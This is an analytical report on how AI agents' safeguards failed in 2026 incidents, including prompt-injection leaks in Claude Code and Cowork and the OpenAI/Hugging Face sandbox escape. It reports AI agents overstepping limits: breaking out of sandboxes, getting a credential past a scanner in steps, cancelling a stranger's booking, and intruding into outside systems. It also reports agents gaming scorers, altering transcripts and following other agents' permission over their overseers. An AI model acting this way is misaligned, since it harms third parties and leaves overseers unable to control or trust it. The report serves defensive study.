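The reported rate is lower, perhaps because every attempt fails in some scenarios or because 0.1 per cent is rounded. Either way, a defence that almost always stops a single attempt is much less effective against someone who can easily keep trying.

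Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three newer Claude models on 72 scenarios, each run 10 times. No attack succeeded with auto mode on. With no safeguards beyond the models themselves, attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so auto mode had little left to improve. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. The result shows that attacks made for an older model did not transfer to the newer ones, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to the newer models.

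### Two failures that ended in a leak

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an internal exercise in which a deceptive email persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

The other leak involved Cowork. A file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them, uploading other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network control allowed the upload because Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to function, was on the list of approved destinations.

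| | Deceived employee | Approved destination |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the harmful instruction | The user, unknowingly | An attacker, through a file |
| What the model did | Obeyed in 24 of 25 runs | Obeyed |
| Where the data went | An unapproved outside server | An attacker's account with an approved service |
| What the environment did | The exercise tested the model's response | Allowed the upload, as designed |
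| What would have stopped it | A limit on destinations, or on reading the credentials | A check on whose account received the files |

The 96 per cent success rate in the exercise and the 0.1 per cent rate on the benchmark measure different kinds of attack. Benchmark attacks arrive in material the agent reads, and the model's defences check them against what the user wants. In the exercise, the harmful request came from the user, so there was no mismatch to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

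Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this leak, by blocking the outgoing message and keeping the credentials out of reach. The sandbox's default settings would not have done both. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can read credential files unless someone blocks them. When a command needs a new network destination, Claude Code asks the user to approve it, and in this case the attacker had deceived the user. To protect a deceived user, administrators have to remove that choice, which they can do by blocking all unlisted destinations.

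The word "only" may also be too strong. By August 2026, Anthropic had given auto mode some absolute rules, including one against sending private data outside. The reviewer should apply these rules whatever the user asks for or intends, although a model still has to recognise each case. Evidence is limited on how well the reviewer resists the user's instructions. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every call in one check when the instruction came through the user's input. That check was meant to validate the test method and did not focus on stolen data.

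Anthropic gives the same explanation for the Cowork leak, that there was nothing unusual for the model's defences to catch, but it is less convincing here. The user had not asked Claude to upload the files, and the instruction came from a document. That makes it an ordinary prompt injection of the kind the benchmark measures, which the model's defences could have stopped.

### What an approved destination permits

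Anthropic had treated its allowlist, the list of approved destinations, as a filter on where data could go. After the leak it came to regard each entry as a grant of capability, because approving a service gives the agent every function available there. If F(*d*) is the set of things an agent can do at destination *d*, a list of *n* destinations grants

F(*d*₁) ∪ F(*d*₂) ∪ … ∪ F(*d*ₙ).

An administrator who approves ten names may therefore grant hundreds of functions, and a service can add more after approval. A code-sharing site, for example, lets an agent download a public library but also publish a private one. Anthropic's documentation warns about such broad entries.

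In Cowork, file uploads to Anthropic go to the same address whether the receiving account belongs to the user, which is normal use, or to a stranger, which is theft. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests made with an attacker's credentials fail. It also blocks some options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

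The proxy has to be on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But a control inside the virtual machine is more exposed to an agent that takes over the guest system. If such an agent disabled the proxy, a list based only on destinations would again let the upload through.

Anthropic had already built a narrower control into the web version of Claude Code, released in October 2025. This version handles git, the standard tool for sharing code changes, through a separate proxy, and the real credentials stay outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the content of each request, for example whether it pushes changes only to the permitted branch, before adding the credentials and forwarding the request. Like the bank's payment gate in the previous section, it approves a particular operation and not just a recipient.

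Checking operations takes more work than listing addresses, because somebody has to write rules for each service. Cutting off the network is simpler, but it prevents some legitimate work. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, network isolation reduced attack success from 57.1 to 0.8 per cent, but the share of legitimate requirements that agents met fell by 24.5 percentage points. Work that needed the network accounted for 161 of the 162 failed checks behind that fall, and purely local coding hardly changed. Complete isolation therefore does little harm to tasks that need no connection. Other tasks need some destinations open, and safety then depends on what the agent can do at each of them.

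Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the flaw first became known in Claude Code in October 2025. The security firm PromptArmor found it in Cowork the following January, and its researchers wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier problem without fixing it and had advised users not to share folders containing sensitive files. That advice made the user responsible again, in a product designed for people who may not be able to judge the risk.

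### Why the custom parts failed

Anthropic found that the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter had been dependable, while its own allowlist proxy had failed. Its custom code in Claude Code also failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, opening a downloaded project could run a command that an attacker had placed in its settings. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing any project settings.

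Anthropic's explanation is that many organisations use the standard components, and skilled attackers have been trying to break them since well before AI agents existed. Only a new proxy's developers and a few outside researchers have looked for mistakes in it. Anthropic had expected the newer parts to be weaker and concentrated its review of claude.ai on them, but its most serious incident still came from a custom proxy.

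Age is probably only part of the reason. A hypervisor has to isolate its guests, which is a clear task and the same for every customer. The proxy's rules had to reflect what Cowork users would want, which nobody had fully defined. The proxy let approved traffic through as Anthropic intended, but the intention was wrong. A mature proxy with the same list of destinations would have allowed the same upload.

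Using standard components reduces one kind of failure, but developers still have to decide for each product which folders to share, which services to approve and when to trust a project. These decisions are part of the trusted computing base even when they are only a few lines in a settings file. NVIDIA advises that an agent should never be able to change its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, because the commands in them often run outside the sandbox.

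Anthropic's comparison is also limited to flaws that people found and reported in three products from one company. The absence of a known escape does not prove that none exists, as Anderson argued about tiger teams.

### What customers' security software could not see

Large companies usually install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch programs and files for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software could not monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that protects the user's computer from Claude also prevents the security software from inspecting the files and programs inside it. On the user's computer, the virtual machine appears only as a single hypervisor process.

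The loss of visibility weakens detection more than prevention. The virtual machine still keeps Claude out of other folders, but the security team may not find out if Claude deletes files in the shared one. Compliance rules also require some companies to monitor every computer, and an uninspected virtual machine leaves a gap in that monitoring.

Administrators can retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this does not replace live monitoring. Anthropic also points out that if a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so it may not reveal the theft. Claude Code and Cowork can therefore use a small, fast classifier to check what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this adds delay and still misses some attacks.

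## A long-running OpenAI model whose single steps looked acceptable

A log of permitted requests is hard to interpret even after one short job, and harder after an agent has worked alone for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model built to work for long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored the model. The company soon observed behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and it paused access while it changed the model and its safeguards.

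### What the model did

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

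OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced. The leaked information was only a training technique, but if it had been a password, OpenAI could not have withdrawn that either.

In the other case, a user asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then got the same credential past the scanner through several steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI does not report whether the model obtained the solutions.

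The speedrun is weak evidence that controls on actions fail because they don't detect the model's reasons. An egress control can enforce "Post to Slack and nowhere else" without any information about motives, because the rule only restricts destinations. The rule was right, but the sandbox enforcing it had a hole.

The credential case is stronger evidence, because the scanner checked pieces of a plan separately, with no information about the whole. Better enforcement might still have helped. A label like ActPlane's on the credential's source could have stayed with the data when its form changed. A credential limited to the user's own submissions would not have given access to anyone else's.

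Both cases are also evidence against behavioural evaluation, since OpenAI had tested the model and missed the problem. The model's persistence helps to explain why, because repeated attempts make a success more likely, as with repeated prompt injections. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a model that stops after five attempts will succeed about 0.5 per cent of the time, and one that makes a thousand will succeed about 63 per cent of the time. Evaluations with short tasks measure something close to the lower figure, even if the model treats restrictions the same way in short and long tasks.

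### From single actions to whole trajectories

Many safety controls check one action at a time and block it, allow it or ask the user to approve it. OpenAI argues that for long-running models, developers must also ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

Kernel labels can already block combinations of actions that somebody listed in advance. A trajectory monitor reviews the agent's whole sequence of steps and is meant to catch combinations missing from that list.

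OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether the work should continue. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported in March that an earlier monitor for coding agents reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. That monitor could detect misconduct but, unlike the new one, could not stop the model before it took further steps.

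Pausing leaves the decision whether to continue to the user, who wants the task finished. Users may tire of these alerts, as Claude Code's users did of permission prompts, but they should see fewer of them, each based on a longer record of the agent's actions. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

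By October 2026, OpenAI had a larger system for monitoring its internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides it into layers, ranging from activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal values) to human responders. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes other layers. A reviewing model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigative agent can read the available transcripts, check the task's purpose and run code to examine the evidence.

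For internal coding work, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. After summarising, the agent no longer works from its full history, and a reviewer that reads only the latest part of the transcript could miss how a plan began. The investigative agent can read transcripts from before and after each summary.

OpenAI is also moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, which would have meant a review during the hour that the model spent looking for a weakness in the sandbox. But a fast agent could make thousands of tool calls between two reviews, so fixed limits are still needed to stop actions that are quick and irreversible. In September, the monitoring system responded quickly, but only after a model had reached the live internet during training. It flagged the model within 15 minutes of that access, and a person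 began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

### Evaluations built from the incidents

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new adversarial evaluations. It wanted test tasks to resemble real use in content and length. It reports that improving the model on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

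The investigation also found a partial explanation. OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. A log of system calls could not have shown this, because a model that has lost track of the instruction "post only to Slack" may make the same upload as one that remembers it but ignores it. Memory training would help only with the forgetting, and OpenAI does not say which happened in the speedrun.

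An evaluation built from an incident tests for a failure that somebody has already found. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a "time bomb", because the patches may remove the visible failures but leave their common cause. OpenAI's remedy for memory partly meets this objection, since it addresses a general weakness rather than one particular act.

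OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so it pairs testing with limited deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This approach works only if the first occurrence of each new failure is small enough to recover from, which depends largely on the limits placed on the model's environment. It also requires a willingness to pause even when staff find the model useful. OpenAI did pause in this case, and an employee quoted by thezvi remarked that doing so slowed the company's own progress somewhat.

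### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The company reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It does not report the number of environments, or how many misaligned actions the safeguards caught or missed.

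Without those numbers, the result could come from a monitor that catches 8 of 10 bad actions or one that catches 30 of 100, since either would be a considerable improvement on catching almost none. The choice of environments also favours the safeguards, because OpenAI designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. As with ActPlane's repaired rules, a retest on known cases provides little evidence about new ones.

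Another limitation OpenAI notes is that the model may not repeat the same bad action in every replay, partly because its behaviour is somewhat random and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If a replay raises no alert, either the monitor missed something or the model behaved well that time, and someone has to read the record to tell which. Running the monitor on the original transcripts would remove this uncertainty, but it would not show what the agent does after the monitor pauses it.

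OpenAI describes three of the misses:

- The model started a second coding agent with its permission checks switched off, although the task did not require this.
- After finding that a resource had disappeared, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to log in to machines belonging to other employees.
- When its commands stopped responding, it tried to end every process it had permission to end on that machine.

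The last two did little harm because the logins to other employees' machines failed and the command to end the processes timed out before it ran. The monitor did not stop either one. "Low severity" here refers to the outcome, and the same decisions could have done more damage with slightly different permissions.

OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post, and reported no serious circumvention after restoring it. That record covers only this deployment. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed a day after the post, came from agents in an evaluation.

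### Chain of thought as evidence of reasons

In the credential case, the model said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get round the scanner. A monitor with access to that text did not have to infer the model's purpose from its actions. A kernel monitor lacks this evidence, which could distinguish two runs with identical system calls.

The model's openness also makes this an easy case. A monitor that catches a model announcing its plan may not catch one that writes less. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divide monitorability into legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model score both, and frontier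 models in late 2025 scored high on difficult benchmarks. They warn that the method measures a model's default behaviour and does not replace tests with deliberately evasive models.

In theory, coverage should be good on hard problems, because a language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it has to write something down, so it must do part of a long problem in the written text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of reasoning on school mathematics, found some support for this. When models were given swapped reasoning traces, their accuracy collapsed only on large problems. But the study also found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems.

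This argument holds better for long calculations than for motives. A model that plans a complicated attack may have to write out the plan. But the tidying agent in the earlier example, which archives a failing test to hide its own mistake, needs to make only one short decision. It could do that without writing about it, and its chain of thought might contain only a sensible reason for archiving old tests.

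OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measures monitorability. One model performs a task, and a second model receives part of the record and answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the task and ask whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. This checks directly whether the text reveals an influence on the model. The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

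g-mean² = (share of true cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared).

A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. One that catches 90 per cent of true cases and clears 80 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, than in earlier models. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated models' poor control over their reasoning text as a safeguard.

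The finding weakens the best objection to enforcement below the model, which is that only the model's own text reveals the reasons for its actions. The less the text reveals, the less a monitor gains by reading it as well as the actions. This may be tolerable for many severe harms, because OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough without the reasoning. It is a bigger problem for subtle misconduct. A model that deliberately does badly on a safety test may give the same wrong answers as one that cannot do better, and its actions would then not show whether it did so on purpose.

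OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's alignment the primary protection and monitoring an additional layer. It reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so if Astra writes less about what it is doing, that could explain some of the drop in flags. This doubt doesn't apply to other tests in the system card, which scored actions directly and also favoured Astra.

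Monitorability seems likely to decline further. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect signs of it, which are how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call both signs imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

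Design choices could speed up the decline in monitorability. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. The system card does not specify the limit. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

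A developer can also destroy this evidence by training on it carelessly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites research in which models penalised for bad reasoning during training still cheated but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI could safely read the traces from the credential case to understand what had happened, but training the model not to write such things might have hidden the behaviour without stopping it.

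### A stranger's place on the waitlist

A control can sometimes prevent harm without any information about the agent's reasons, provided it checks the right facts about the action. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI agent to help him get into a popular gym class. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that Andrew was fourth on a waitlist and asked if the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place, then told Andrew that he had moved up to third and that the booking system did not check who was cancelling what.

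The Coalition for Secure AI, CoSAI (2026), an industry body, calls the cancellation "unprompted". That is accurate for the method but not the goal, since Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also reports that Andrew had asked to move up. The Australian Signals Directorate, ASD (2026), a government security agency, more carefully says that the agent achieved what the user requested in a way he had not explicitly approved, and that it could not reverse the result.

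No sandbox would have helped, because the agent never left the systems it had permission to use. It sent a request to an endpoint (an address where a service accepts a particular kind of request) that Andrew's account was allowed to use. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software checked whether customers could book and join waitlists, but not whether the booking they cancelled was their own.

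CoSAI therefore separates access to an endpoint from authority over the object behind it. It recommends tying every action to a principal (the person or agent on whose authority it happens), an action, a resource and a condition. For the gym, the server could apply a rule like this:

```
allow cancel(reservation) only if
    the account may cancel reservations
    and owner(reservation) = the account's owner
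    and the class has not started
```

When the agent tries to cancel the stranger's place, the server looks up the owner, finds that it is not Andrew and refuses. The check has the main strength of enforcement below the model, because it works the same way whether the agent was being helpful, testing the system or acting on a planted instruction. It would also stop Andrew if he sent the request himself. However, it belongs in the gym's server, because a kernel on Andrew's side would have registered only an encrypted message to an approved address.

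CoSAI also recommends bounded delegation. When a user delegates work to an agent, or that agent delegates part of it to another, the recipient should get no more authority than the delegator has. Andrew might let his agent book classes but not cancel them, and any helper it started would inherit that limit. If a service cannot express the narrower permission, CoSAI says the request should fail.

### Where finer authorisation runs out

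These fixes have to come from whoever runs the service, and neither Andrew nor the maker of his agent could repair the gym's software. A gateway on Andrew's side could have blocked all cancellations, but then the agent could not have cancelled his own classes either. Some users also need broad authority for their work. A receptionist's agent must be able to cancel any customer's booking, so an ownership check would do little to help it choose the right ones.

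Even a perfect ownership check can allow actions that a user is permitted to take but doesn't want. The table compares the stranger's cancellation with three invented requests, all of which the agent makes from Andrew's account.

| Request | Endpoint check | Ownership check | Did Andrew want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel Andrew's Tuesday class, which he cannot attend | Allows | Allows | Yes |
| Cancel the stranger's place on the waitlist | Allows | Refuses | No |
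| Cancel Andrew's Friday class to make room for the popular one | Allows | Allows | No |
| Send the first person on the waitlist a false message that the class is off | Allows | Allows | No |

The gym could prevent the unwanted Friday cancellation by asking Andrew to confirm every cancellation. This would work if he read the question, but each added confirmation brings back approval fatigue.

The false message is harder to prevent. Andrew owns the account and may write to other customers, and the stranger would give up the place voluntarily, so each step would pass the ownership check. To stop the agent, a monitor would have to read the message and find out that the class was still going ahead. It might also need to see the agent's reasoning, since an agent that had misread the timetable could send the same message by mistake.

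## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, the day after publishing its account of the long-running model, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious failure in which agents in an internal test had escaped their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole episode, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and why.

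METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for much of the reading. METR warns that the model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

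### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the benchmark to find out how good a model could be at hacking, so it switches off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. During these tests, the sandbox has to provide protection that several layers share in an ordinary product.

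About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

No OpenAI model had solved any of 198 tasks in the benchmark, and many of these may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for another way to succeed. Their sandbox let them reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and they abused this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

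METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the benchmark's scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the flags but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

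Probably no one would list a mistaken belief about a marking scheme as a threat in advance. This supports the case for limits that apply whatever the agent's reasons for acting.

### From the first message to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message asking other agents for a missing file | Did not yet notice |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, one team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
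| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | Received an alert, traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the compromise and rebuilt the service with tighter limits |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
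| 19 July | Took over a research cluster at OpenAI | Received an alert, investigated and began stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as staff closed their routes | Linked the agents to Hugging Face and disclosed the incident the next day |

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents was triggered by activity inside its own network that played no part in the attack.

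The agents moved much faster than the people responding to them. At Hugging Face, they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine beneath their container. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool, though OpenAI does not report that agents used them to interfere with the tool.

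### What each layer did

| Layer | In place | Off or missing | What failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A separate container for each run | Nothing switched off | Agents gained control outside it | No success reported |
| Virtual machine | One around the test sandbox | A rule that every run must use one | Two agents took full control inside it | No reported escape to the hypervisor |
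| Network boundary | No direct internet access | A block on the shared service's own route out | The service carried agents' requests to the internet | It refused a direct connection on 9 July |
| Alerting | A tool that watched network and account activity | Monitors that read the chain of thought | No alert exposed the attack on Hugging Face | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Human response | On-call security staff | Clear rules on when to stop a run | Staff let the June run continue | Staff removed 22 accounts that agents had created |
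| Model training | Training for persistence and teamwork | Production prompts, classifiers and automatic review | Training had rewarded similar cheating | Some agents refused to take part |

On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. Control of the first two layers, the container and the virtual machine, was therefore not enough to reach the internet. The agent got out only through the shared service, which could make connections on its behalf. Anderson's requirement that every access go through the check had not been met for that service.

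The shared service also weakened two protections at once. OpenAI had intended to isolate agents from one another and from the internet, but all of them could reach the service, and many used the same login. If agents have a one-in-ten chance of defeating each protection, and the chances are independent, they have a one-in-a-hundred chance of defeating both. That chance can be as high as one in ten when both protections depend on the same service. In its report, OpenAI now calls for overlapping, independent controls.

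OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour it later had to contain. One agent, told to recreate a software library without access to the original, found a way to copy the original and earned a high reward. Agents also probed the surrounding systems more often as a training run that contributed to the research model progressed.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, but continued after another agent, which had no authority to do so, posted permission to go ahead. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few objected or left, but their refusals could not protect Hugging Face while hundreds of others carried on.

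### When agents alter the record

Some agents tried to make their transcripts look better to an imagined scorer. After breaking out of their containers, they could make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined. All the alterations it found were small, obvious tests, but METR accepts that it could have missed subtler ones.

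OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors rely on. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR found the changes in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The monitors may use a different record, but neither account establishes whether they do.

If an agent can change the record, monitoring its behaviour depends on containing the agent. Ordinary software produces the history that a trajectory monitor reads, so the monitor's trusted computing base includes that software and whatever protects it from the agent. The agents made much less effort to disguise their chain of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have learned to write it without regard to who reads it because OpenAI doesn't train on it.

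### Whether production safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". METR did not check this claim because its investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were. Several kinds of evidence support the claim, some stronger than others.

OpenAI's products use classifiers to stop dangerous hacking requests, and the company reports that these would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. METR also thinks classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. But every ExploitGym task involves hacking, so the same classifiers would probably flag an agent that did exactly what the test asked, and they would have stopped the test along with the attack. These assessments are useful evidence about what customers can do with the model, but they do not show that the classifiers can distinguish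 an agent that leaves its task from one that stays within it.

The company also measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task when it runs with a production harness and system prompt. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of the rate with a simpler research prompt. The technical report attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. It does not name the model tested. METR was told that the research model behind most of the attack was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers, so the experiment may have used a different one.

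This test launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold reduction in the roughly 700 attackers would leave about seven. That might still be enough, because one agent that finds a way out can post it for the others, although they would also be less likely to use it.

OpenAI reports that Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks tool calls needing extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run tested. OpenAI does not give the number of runs or the rate of false alarms. In a product, the reviewer can block the action or ask the user. A large automated test has no user to ask, so OpenAI would have to decide in advance what happens after a flag.

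OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors with this incident in mind, which limits the estimate's value as evidence. OpenAI's earlier replay test has the same limitation. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

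The evidence makes a similar attack by an ordinary customer's agent look much less likely. It is less reassuring about OpenAI's research, where the company ran an unreleased and highly persistent model without these protections.

### Alerts that people dismissed

Scanning of the research network set off the June alert two weeks before the intrusion. One might expect such scanning during a hacking test, and an alert carries little information when normal work also sets it off.

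Invented figures make the point. Suppose agents leave their assigned task in 1 per cent of runs, and the alert fires in 90 per cent of those. If it also fires in 60 per cent of the runs where agents stay on task, the chance that an alert is a true one is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%.

For agents doing office work, the same alert might fire in only 0.1 per cent of normal runs. The chance that an alert signals a real escape would then be about 90 per cent, even though the tool is no better at detecting escapes.

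This explains why staff might distrust the alert, but their own investigation also found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way through the network, neither of which was part of the task. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and has since written rules on when staff must stop a run.

During the July repair, staff found an unauthorised administrator account, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route that agents had used. But the leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the messages between agents were, even though another team had noticed some in May. They fixed the software fault without knowing why the agents had exploited it, although the agents' chains of thought contained much of the explanation.

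On 31 August, Anthropic admitted to a related problem. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed training environments in use for too long. The blogger Alderson compares this with OpenAI's June alert and finds OpenAI's version "less blunt" but its timeline also damning. The two cases differ in seriousness, since Anthropic's reviewers were judging training environments and not a network under attack. But in both cases the software raised a valid warning, and a more accurate detector would not have fixed what happened next.

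### Whether a better sandbox would have held

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company with a commercial interest in the question, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have made a great difference to the incident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar view, blaming incomplete mediation and excess privilege.

Good evidence supports this reading. OpenAI gave many runs the same login to a service that had its own internet connection, and kept exposing a version of it after agents had abused it. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get out of one of the service's containers.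 OpenAI later removed the service from this research environment, which suggests that the exception had been optional.

The *TechRadar* article recommends scoring the layers of a sandbox separately, including its network boundary and its handling of credentials. Strength scores range from 0 for no enforcement to 4 for structural limits, with 1 for rules that a program can ignore and 3 for kernel limits that cannot be undone once applied. Such a scale would help buyers compare products. But OpenAI's block on direct internet access could have scored high even though the shared service offered a way round it, so an assessor would also have to trace every indirect route.

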